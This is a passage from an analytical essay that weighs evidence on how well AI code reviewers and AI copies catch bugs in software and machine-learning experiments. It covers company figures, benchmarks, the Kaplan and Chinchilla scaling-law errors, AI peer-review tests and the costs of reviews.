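That calculation assumes that the verifying agents run informative checks. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that many checks run by bug-fixing agents were uninformative. For example, an agent might try to fix how a program writes dates in different countries, then test only that the output is text, which was already true before the fix. Xu and Wu took the checks that had passed on the agents' fixes and ran them again on the original faulty code. Of those they could compare,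 46% could not show that the bug was gone. In about 24% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a fix with no better evidence than such checks.

A verifying agent could make the same mistake in reverse by running a test that passes whether or not the stopping rule is wrong, and then dismissing a correct report. Telling the repair agents that their check also passed on the faulty code helped a little, cutting the share of poorly supported fixes by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder to consider their evidence.

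### What the companies report

A review comment prevents a bug only if it is right, the programmer acts on it, and no test or later reader would have caught the bug anyway. Most of the companies' figures count comments or programmers' responses to them.

After Anthropic introduced its AI review system, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Many more changes now get some scrutiny, but these figures measure only comments, and the company does not say how many of the bugs would have reached users. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though an engineer who ignores a doubtful comment may not bother to mark it.

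The system found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. For changes of fewer than 50 lines, it found issues in 31%, with an average of 0.5. It therefore found at least 10 issues per thousand lines in the small changes and at most 7.5 in the large ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the agents may search them less thoroughly, even though more agents review them. A test with planted bugs could tell these explanations apart.

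Anthropic also describes two individual bugs. One was in a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped a service from checking who its users were. The engineer fixed it before merging and said they would not have noticed it themselves. The other was in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, where a mismatch between data types was silently wiping stored encryption keys. That bug was already in the code next to the change, where a hurried reviewer would have had no reason to look. Both are the kind of catch described in the forecasts. A company paying $15 to $25 for an average review would want to know how common such catches are, but two examples chosen by the seller can't show that.

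OpenAI's main figure comes closer to measuring prevented bugs. According to Trębacz, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Some of these changes must have fixed real bugs, but others may have been trivial or unnecessary. Trębacz also says that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes later. This would be direct evidence of prevention, but the article gives no number or comparison group.

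OpenAI chose a somewhat lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. When it checks a model's code during training, where no person has to read the complaints, it accepts more false alarms to catch more problems. A laboratory of copies could do the same. If copies also investigated the comments, the first reviewers could report weaker suspicions than today's engineers would tolerate.

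The reviewer and the coding agent at OpenAI use the same underlying model. The reviewer commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by the agent, and authors acted on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for code written by people. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer also found a larger share of the bugs in human code than in AI-written code, especially when it had little time to think. This could reflect shared blind spots, although the two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote slightly more comments on pull requests from their own product than on those from other products, while Codex wrote about the same number on both. Comment counts cannot show which reviewers missed bugs.

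*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge a change without human review. It has examined more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta found that the changes RADAR reviewed caused production incidents (failures in live services) at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and that developers reversed them a third as often.

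Most of this difference could come from the choice of changes. RADAR first excludes changes to sensitive code and changes from authors or automated tools that do not meet its conditions. A separate program then predicts how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person must rank among the safest 5%, while one from a trusted automated tool need only rank in the safest half. An AI reviewer must then find nothing risky and be highly confident. The changes it accepts typically delete unused code, tidy the layout or add tests. Some purely mechanical changes skip the AI reviewer.

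Adams and colleagues give an example of how well such a risk score can work: flagging the riskiest 10% of changes might catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate among the flagged changes would then be

(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

times the rate among the rest. Sorting the changes would produce this gap even if the same person reviewed all of them. RADAR's stricter limits and its other exclusions could widen it further.

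The important comparison is between RADAR and human review of the same low-risk changes. Meta could test this by sending a random sample of eligible changes to people. So far, Adams and colleagues address the question only in a footnote, which seems to mean that experts examined RADAR's incidents and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Either way, RADAR leaves reviewers more time for riskier code.

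### Tests on known bugs

Benchmarks can measure detection because the researchers know about some of the bugs in advance. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) starts with bugs that developers had fixed in well-known Python projects and traces each one back to the pull request that introduced it. It includes only bugs that a careful reviewer could reasonably have noticed. All of these bugs got past the original reviewers, so the AI might have prevented any that it finds.

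On the 174 pull requests that the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5.2 found 27% of the bugs in a single pass. When they told it to look again for anything it had missed, it found 33%. Its precision was only 3.6% with the single pass and 5.1% with the second look, but this measure counts every comment that wasn't about the known bug as wrong. Another AI model judged 84% of the single-pass comments useful, and 66% after the second look.

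By these percentages, the single pass found 47 bugs and made about 1,320 comments, about 216 of them useless. With the second look, GPT-5.2 found 57 bugs and made about 380 useless comments. Each extra bug therefore came with roughly 16 more useless comments, which is a lot for a person to read. But GPT-5.2 is now an old model. The test also gave it only the changed lines and a description, so an agent that can search the project might do better.

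*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could find bugs in whole projects. The researchers took 20 projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. An agent checking a whole project in one session found less than 1% of them. When the researchers divided each project into small groups of files and gave each group its own session, agents found about ten times as many. This supports dividing the work among Ava's copies. Even so, the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 20.8% of the bugs.

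No more than 8.1% of any agent's findings matched the maintainers' fixes, but a panel of AI models confirmed 84% of the rest as real bugs. To confirm a bug, the panel had to demonstrate it on a realistic input. Paina and colleagues graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with the panel in 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. They estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

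Those bugs may be unimportant, or nobody may have noticed them. Agents reported more wrong arithmetic and comparisons than maintainers fixed, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kind of input. Paina and colleagues suspect that people mainly find bugs with visible effects and that agents are better at finding logic mistakes that make results subtly wrong. If so, agents may be more useful for research code than their overlap with the maintainers' fixes suggests, because silent bugs produce subtly wrong results.

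An older comparison also found that people and AI notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 reviewed 240 pull requests on which people had made 739 suggestions. It recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the people did but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. Replacing human reviewers with that model would have meant missing most of the issues they raised, but using it alongside them would have caught more problems.

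*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) used a controlled experiment to test whether AI reviews help people find faults. As mentioned earlier, developers with AI help found more minor faults, but the number of serious faults they found did not increase. The 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of code with planted faults and considered most of ChatGPT's points valid. The experiment is small and the model is several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about today's reviewers. But it is one of the few studies that compare people with and without AI help on faults of known severity.

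### What several reviews by one model add

According to premise 4, many copies catch more bugs than one. Researchers have tested this by having one model review the same code several times and pooling the results.

A second look helps a little. In Song's experiment, a second Claude review raised the share of planted errors found from 37% to 43%. The gain in CR-Bench was similar, from 27% to 33%, but there the second look continued from the first instead of starting afresh.

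The results of Paina and colleagues go up to five reviews. A single run of Muse Spark 1.3 found 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs on average, and five runs together found 26.7%. If the runs had been independent, five would have found

1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 ≈ 0.58,

or 58%. The five runs were worth about 1.8 independent ones. That is close to what the theory of shared blind spots would lead one to expect, but it is also a real gain, since the total rose by two-thirds without a better model.

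Repeated runs may add much less when a model finds a given bug either every time or not at all. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from the security company Snyk, ran the same AI searches for security flaws five times. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own tool had also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs. Another 161 findings did not match the tool's reports, and 80 of these appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Pooling the runs would therefore have added few known flaws and many unconfirmed reports. Some of those reports may be real flaws that Snyk's tool missed, so a laboratory would have to investigate them before judging whether the extra runs were worthwhile.

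Extra copies can add nothing. *Pramana* (2026) set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary by chance, to zero, and three reviews by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical verdicts.

The gain also depends on what happens to the pooled comments. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from Python projects. They gave several reviews of the same pull request to a model, which combined the points it classified as valid into a single report. This raised the combined F1 score by up to 43.67%, though the largest gain started from a low score. The score also covers problems such as outdated documentation, so it does not show how many more bugs the pooled reviews caught.

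By contrast, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) kept every comment from two different models, and the F1 score fell because the second model added false alarms but few correct findings. In 19 of the 150 code samples, none of the five models tested found anything. The filtering step may explain much of the difference between the two results, though the tests also used different models and code. But a filter may throw out a correct finding that only one reviewer made. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) avoids this by counting a fault as found if any reading reports it. It also gives the false alarm rate next to every detection rate, since a reviewer that flagged every line would detect every fault.

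Keeping only the problems that several copies report is a poor way to remove false alarms if the copies make the same mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) gave AI reviewers short programs and asked for a verdict on each. Of 167 correct programs that a reviewer had rejected, a second review accepted only 28, so requiring two rejections would have removed 17% of these false alarms. In the tests by Paina and colleagues, 10.5% of the findings that GPT-5.6 Luna repeated in all ten runs matched a maintainer's fix, compared with 7.0% of the findings in a typical run. Agreement among copies is some evidence that a bug is real, but a check that runs the code can provide much stronger evidence.

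None of these trials used anywhere near Aschenbrenner's thousand copies, and most compare one review with two or five. They support the weak form of premise 4, that several copies catch more than one copy does. If the five-run result is typical, four more copies will also miss most of the bugs that a single copy misses.

### What happened after teams adopted AI review

The largest field study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), measured how teams conducted their reviews. It followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects as the projects moved from human review to AI models and then to agents. The time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 days to 5.9 in those that adopted agents quickly. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily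 on the earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

Review quality did not improve along with speed. Zhong and colleagues measured it by counting "review smells", warning signs such as a very large change or a missing description. In the periods with AI reviewers, at least one smell appeared in 69% to 76% of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78% to 94% of those that involved AI. The main reason for the difference was a smell that occurs when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests, as an AI that reviews everything always will. Relying on one reviewer could matter, for the reasons in the previous section, but the study did not count the bugs that reviewers found or missed.

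Some of the speed seems to have come from people replying only briefly. In the fastest kinds of review, an agent usually posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but the change looked "very reasonable", and the team merged it. If people read less because an agent has already commented, the agent has to catch the problems they now miss before quality can improve.

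The same shift happened inside a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

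The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company doubled its output and replaced much of its human review without a rise in the failures these measures can detect. This is better evidence for AI review than a count of comments, because it shows what happened to the code afterwards.

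It still can't show that the AI reviewers prevented bugs. They arrived for everyone at about the same time, along with better coding models, so there was no comparable group without them. He and colleagues also estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones in AI-written code. And developers reverse or fix a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a silent bug in a program that scores experiments could leave both measures unchanged for months.

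## Checking experiments whose code runs and whose results are wrong

In ordinary software, people usually know what the right output is, so a reviewer can check a sorting function by giving it a list and looking at the result. A laboratory runs an experiment because nobody knows the answer yet. Suppose a new data filter appears to lower the loss by 0.1. A test can show that the program averages the losses correctly, but the reviewer has no known correct value to compare the 0.1 with.

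Mathematics is easier to check than experiments because a proof can be written as code, which a proof checker such as Lean accepts only if every step follows from axioms and earlier results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026). The checker would reject a proof broken by a sign error, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

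Experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker. A program like Lean could in principle verify that a data filter follows its specification, but the specification may allow documents from a website that also supplied the test documents.

### Five kinds of error

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They pointed out that "bugs" in a broad sense include not only coding mistakes but also cases where a researcher is confused about a question, runs an experiment on it and realises from the results that the question was misguided. One of them thought avoiding subtle bugs of this kind would make research much more efficient.

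With that addition, the errors that let an experiment finish normally fall into five kinds:

- Coding slip: the program does something its author did not intend, like the old data loader that shuffled the labels.
- Data leakage: the model sees test material during training, as in the example of the leaked website.
- Faulty measurement: the number does not measure what the researcher thinks it does, as in Epoch AI's test, where GPT-6 Astra's low token budget made other models look less capable.
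- Unfair tuning: one method in a comparison gets better settings than another.
- Misguided question: the experiment gives a correct answer that is no help with the decision it was meant to inform.

Unfair tuning is easy to miss because every number in the comparison can be correct. As an illustration, suppose two training methods are equally good, and chance moves the loss of any run up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher runs the old method once. The researcher then runs the new method with 20 different settings, none of which makes any real difference, and reports the best result. The lowest of 20 normally distributed values is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the new method appears to win by

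1.87 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09.

A reviewer who sees only the two final runs cannot know this, but the records of the other 19 runs would reveal it.

### The scaling law that favoured large models

Aschenbrenner's example of a corrected bug, the 2020 scaling laws, involved faulty measurement and unfair tuning. The laws were meant to help laboratories divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (another word for a weight) per token, so

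C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If a laboratory doubles the size of the model, it can afford only half as much text.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is the training compute. By that estimate, a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. They suggested that "Big models may be more important than big data."

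Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and got an exponent of about 0.5. On their figures, ten times as much compute calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had used about the same compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

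*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following the older law took 1.75 times as much compute as following the newer one to reach the same loss with a model on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times as much on the scale of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. PaLM's ratio of text to parameters was close to what the older law recommended, so by this estimate about three-quarters of the compute in a run like PaLM's was unnecessary.

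### Which choices caused the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Laboratories usually lower it gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen much, and their loss was higher than necessary.

This explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the 2020 experiment in a more modern setup and then corrected one choice at a time. They analysed more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

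| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Choices copied from the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Keep the learning rate constant, but tune it and other settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The last layer matters because of how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and its last layer uses a table of the same size to score each possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of both model size and compute because the trends looked cleaner without it. One of their small models had 2 layers and a width of 128, so their formula gives 12 × 2 × 128², or about 0.39 million parameters. The table for their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens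 adds 50,257 × 128, or 6.4 million, so the count omitted 94% of the model. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600, it would omit only 5%. Between these two models, the counted size grows 3,750-fold but the true size only about 230-fold, so the best model size seemed to grow much faster with compute than it really did.

The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model 3,000 warmup steps of 524,288 tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models, the warmup was about as long as the whole run should have been, or longer, so they needed extra text just to get past it. Small budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the amount seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

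The final correction is for unfair tuning between large and small models. Because each step used so many tokens, a small model on its best budget trained for only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted for this, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy to the parameter count, combined with the small size of the models. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training results for 20 models of the sizes used in 2020, and left the embedding table out of the parameter count, as Kaplan and colleagues had. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the table.

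In Porian and colleagues' sequence, the count explains only about 40% of the drop. The two papers differ partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88. But both found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

### Who could have caught it

Aschenbrenner's thousand copies could have read every line of the 2020 code without finding these errors, because as far as anyone has shown, the code did what the team intended. The paper states how the team counted parameters and how long the warmup was.

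A rerun that followed the description would have confirmed the mistake. Porian and colleagues began with such a rerun and got 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other. Checking the predicted losses might not have helped either. The original team had overestimated the loss that small models could reach and underestimated the compute those models used, and these errors nearly cancelled out. Porian and colleagues' curve of best loss against compute therefore looks almost the same with all the original choices as with all the corrections.

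A critical reader could have caught the warmup problem without running anything. A chart in the 2020 paper shows that the best number of training steps was often close to 3,000 or below it. Warmup alone took 3,000 steps, so many of the supposedly best runs had barely finished warming up.

To find the problem with the parameter count, a reader had to be willing to distrust a tidy graph. Leaving out the embedding table made models of different depths fall on a single line, which looks like a good reason to leave it out. A sceptic could have asked whether the conclusion held under a full count, and Pearce and Song's tiny models show that checking would have taken little compute. However, Pearce and Song had a reason to look, because they knew that the two studies disagreed.

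A reviewer could suspect poor tuning from reading alone, but could not confirm it or rule it out. Kaplan and colleagues warned that they might have failed to tune an important setting, and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. The learning-rate schedule would have looked equally suspicious, yet it hardly mattered. A reviewer would have needed new training runs to tell which of the two was the real problem.

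Kaplan and colleagues also noticed in their 2020 paper that two of their trends would eventually contradict each other. At very large scales, the predicted loss fell below what the slowly growing amount of text should allow. They said their laws must break down by then, and conjectured that the crossing point might show where language models reach their best possible performance. A reviewer who thought differently might instead have suspected that the slow growth in text was the mistake.

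This case somewhat supports the claim about copied experts, though not in the form Aschenbrenner describes. Cheap AI researchers could have followed up every caveat and repeated the analysis with every reasonable alternative, which a busy team has little time to do. But they would have needed instructions to question the team's choices as well as its code. Adding more copies of one model would not have helped if they all found the cleaner graph convincing.

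### A coding slip in the correction

The Chinchilla study also contained a silent bug. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their law in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss to the results of all their runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods had suggested about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used.

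Hoffmann and colleagues also gave an implausibly narrow uncertainty range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's study had probably used fewer than 500.

After Besiroglu and colleagues published their analysis, one of the study's lead authors explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. Averaging doesn't change which formula fits best, but it made the error values smaller, so the program stopped searching too early. Rounding in the published constants made the fit worse. When Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula properly, the result agreed with the other two methods at about 20 tokens per parameter.

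A code reviewer could easily have approved the faulty line, because averaging is usually as good as adding. The error was easier to spot in the results. Someone who knew roughly how much can be learned from 400 runs would have distrusted a range of 0.001, and anyone could have seen that the three methods disagreed.

### How common errors are in published papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. The first pass listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and claims that contradict the reported results. The second removed those that looked like false alarms.

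The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of these mistakes, 54% were in mathematics or formulas. Most were minor, but the share of papers with at least one that might affect the results or mislead readers ranged from 24% at ICLR to 36% at TMLR. One paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it must have relied on its training to catch the error.

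Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average number of mistakes per paper would be

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

This estimate is rough because the hand-checked mistakes came from 60 papers in which the checker had already reported something potentially serious, and because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

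Reported mistakes at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the increase, since it also appears when the checker reads only the first ten pages. Researchers may be working more hastily, or newer papers may fit more formulas on each page. Reviewers also have far more to read, as submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. People counting errors by hand could not keep up with that many papers. An earlier assessment of errors in machine learning experiments, which Bianchi and colleagues cite, covered 49 papers.

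These figures leave out most of the errors that matter for an AI laboratory. Bianchi and colleagues told the checker not to comment on experimental design and gave it only the paper, without the code or data. If a paper reports a gain that came from a leaked website, its text, tables and formulas can still agree with each other, so the checker would find nothing to flag.

### How well AI reviewers find planted errors

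Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested newer systems on more varied errors. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. The errors were wrong citations, numerical or mathematical errors, and general problems such as a method that did not match the reported results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Twelve AI reviewers read altered copies of the papers, with four errors in each copy, and a clean copy of every paper.

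One of the twelve reviewers was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies. It looks up cited papers, runs code to check numbers and uses algebra software to check equations. The table shows the percentage of planted errors found by Skepthical and three other reviewers that received similarly detailed instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

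| Field and reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics: Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| Astrophysics: Claude Code | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
| Astrophysics: GPT-5.5 | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Astrophysics: Skepthical | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |
| Machine learning: Claude Opus 4.7 | 58 | 84 | 78 | 69 | 72 |
| Machine learning: Claude Code | 60 | 87 | 71 | 76 | 73 |
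| Machine learning: GPT-5.5 | 58 | 91 | 91 | 84 | 81 |
| Machine learning: Skepthical | 53 | 91 | 78 | 84 | 77 |

Each figure for a single type of error rests on only about 45 errors, so differences of less than 10 points mean little. Still, good reviewers found most of the planted errors, while two small open models trained on review data found less than 3%. The three strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

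Tools helped where the model could not supply the answer by itself. In astrophysics, Claude Code found more numerical and mathematical errors than the same model without tools, because it could write short programs to check for them. Skepthical led on citations in astrophysics because it read the cited papers. In machine learning, models seem able to judge many citations from memory, so looking them up added little.

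However, reviewers often left their tools unused. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced the detailed instructions with a single sentence asking for a referee report, Claude Code wrote no checking programs for the astrophysics papers and found 29% of the errors instead of 61%. Even with the detailed instructions, it never fetched a cited paper, although it could have. A laboratory that wants a copy to run a particular check may have to build that check into the system, as Skepthical does.

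False alarms were fairly rare. Of the problems that Skepthical reported in clean copies, only 3% in astrophysics and 4% in machine learning were clearly false. For the three models that worked alone with detailed instructions, the figure in machine learning ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. In clean machine learning papers, 67% of the stronger systems' complaints about mathematics were false, compared with 3% of their complaints about general issues. A laboratory should therefore be wary of acting on an AI's objection to an equation before something other than a language model has confirmed it.

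AI panels did nearly all the scoring in this benchmark, with a human check on one paper. The planted errors had to be objective and easy to locate, so the test leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments. As in the study by Bianchi and colleagues, the reviewers never saw the code or data behind the results. This could matter because Maier considered agents reliable checkers only when they ran the code.

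### Four ways to check an experiment

A laboratory with many AI copies can check an experiment in at least four ways. Copies can read the paper, code and logs. They can run the code on a case whose answer they already know (a planted-answer test). They can repeat the experiment at a small scale with some choices changed. Or they can rewrite the whole experiment from its description, without seeing the original code. The table gives a rough judgement of how often each method would reveal each kind of error.

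| Kind of error | Reading | Planted answer | Small rerun | Rewriting from the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | Sometimes | Often | Rarely, if it reuses the code | Often |
| Data leakage | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely, if it reuses the data | Only if the copy collects new data |
| Faulty measurement | Sometimes | Often | If it changes the measure | Rarely, if the description specifies the measure |
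| Unfair tuning | If the records show all the runs | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Misguided question | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Rarely |

Reading is the only method that applies to every kind of error, but it often ends in a suspicion that somebody has to test. Reading also depends on what the laboratory has recorded. In the tuning example, a copy could find the 19 discarded runs in the full logs but not in the finished paper.

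Planted answers are the closest thing an experiment has to an ordinary software test. To check a program that fits scaling laws, a copy can invent a law, generate artificial losses from it and see whether the program recovers the right constants. This would probably have exposed the fitting bug in the Chinchilla study before publication. In a simulation of this kind, Pearce and Song started from a law with an exponent of about 0.5, applied the way of counting that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, and got almost 0.8. Kaplan and colleagues could have run the same test at the time with an invented law.

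Different errors call for different planted answers. A copy can run the comparison with the old data filter on both sides, so that any gain larger than chance variation must come from the procedure. If one side then gets 20 tuning attempts and the other gets one, the difference shows how much the extra tuning improves the result. To check a search for leaked test documents, a copy can add some to the training text, including a few that are translated or lightly edited, and count how many the search finds. Each test covers only the errors its designer thought of, so a search that finds every planted document may still miss other kinds of copying.

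Small reruns show which choices a result depends on. Porian and colleagues used them to find which choices in the 2020 study were harmful and which one was harmless. A full set of their simpler runs took about 1/3,800 of the compute that trained Chinchilla. The researchers Forethought interviewed said that large experiments lose little time to bugs because laboratories often try them at a small scale first.

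But a small rerun can also mislead. One interviewee noted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, works on GPT-3 but might not improve a model as small as GPT-2. A small rerun might therefore wrongly reject such methods. By contrast, the errors in the 2020 study, the omitted table and the long warmup, matter less as models grow. A checker should therefore run several model sizes and see whether the result changes steadily with size.

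Rewriting an experiment from its description catches mistakes that exist only in the original code, such as averaging where the authors meant to add. It also reveals choices that the description leaves out, because the new code will differ on some of them. It is poor at catching errors in the description, as the faithful repeat of the 2020 study showed, and mistakes that many AI agents share, like the wrong circle in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment. A laboratory could give some copies only the question and let them design their own experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues did something similar when they returned to the 2020 question with larger models and three methods of their own.

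None of these methods helps much if the experiment was designed to answer the wrong question. Both scaling studies measured which model reaches the lowest loss for a given training budget. But a company that serves its model to millions of users also pays to run it, and work cited by Porian and colleagues shows that including this cost favours smaller models trained on more text. The company could therefore follow a correct scaling law and still build a model that is too large. A reviewer would only notice this by knowing how the company plans to use the model, which may not be in the paper, the code or the logs.

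## What a review costs and how many are worth buying

Checking an experiment always takes someone's time or some compute, so a laboratory has to decide which experiments to check and when to stop. Copies would change this decision mainly by reducing the resources that judgement requires.

An hour of a top researcher's time costs the laboratory the value of the work they would otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher earns $300 an hour and adds $1,000 an hour to the value of the laboratory's work. An hour spent reviewing a colleague's code then costs $1,000, because the laboratory pays the salary either way. Kamalı and colleagues cite advice not to review more than 200 lines of code an hour, so a 1,000-line change would take at least five hours.

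Running another copy costs only the compute it uses. A laboratory can assign a copy to a dull review without giving up more valuable work, because it can start another copy for that work. Training the model may cost a billion dollars, but the laboratory pays this once. Spread over 100 million hours of work, it comes to $10 an hour, and over a billion hours, $1. That money is already spent when the laboratory decides whether to buy one more review, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Training a person, by contrast, takes many years and produces only one expert.

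### When a first review pays

Let p be the chance that an experiment contains a serious bug, d the detection rate of a review, L the loss if nobody catches the bug, and c the price of the review. A first review pays on average when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose one experiment in five has a serious bug that would waste the whole run, and a review finds half of these bugs. Then p × d = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so a $1,000 expert review pays only on runs worth more than $10,000, while a $20 AI review pays on runs worth more than $200.

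A $2 million run is worth reviewing at either price. Cheap copies make the biggest difference to runs worth between $200 and $10,000, which are too small to justify an expert's time. Even an AI that found only a tenth as many bugs as the expert would justify its price on runs worth more than $2,000.

L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a wrong result can cost far more than the run that produced it. A $500 test of a data filter may determine which text goes into a $2 million run.

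### What AI reviews cost in 2026

The $20 in this example is the midpoint of the $15 to $25 that Anthropic charged for an average review in March 2026. Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, still gave that range after an update in July. The price rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the code and the number of suspected problems the agents have to verify. A team that orders a new review for each revision pays for every one. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, some developers doubted that this would be practical for teams with many pull requests.

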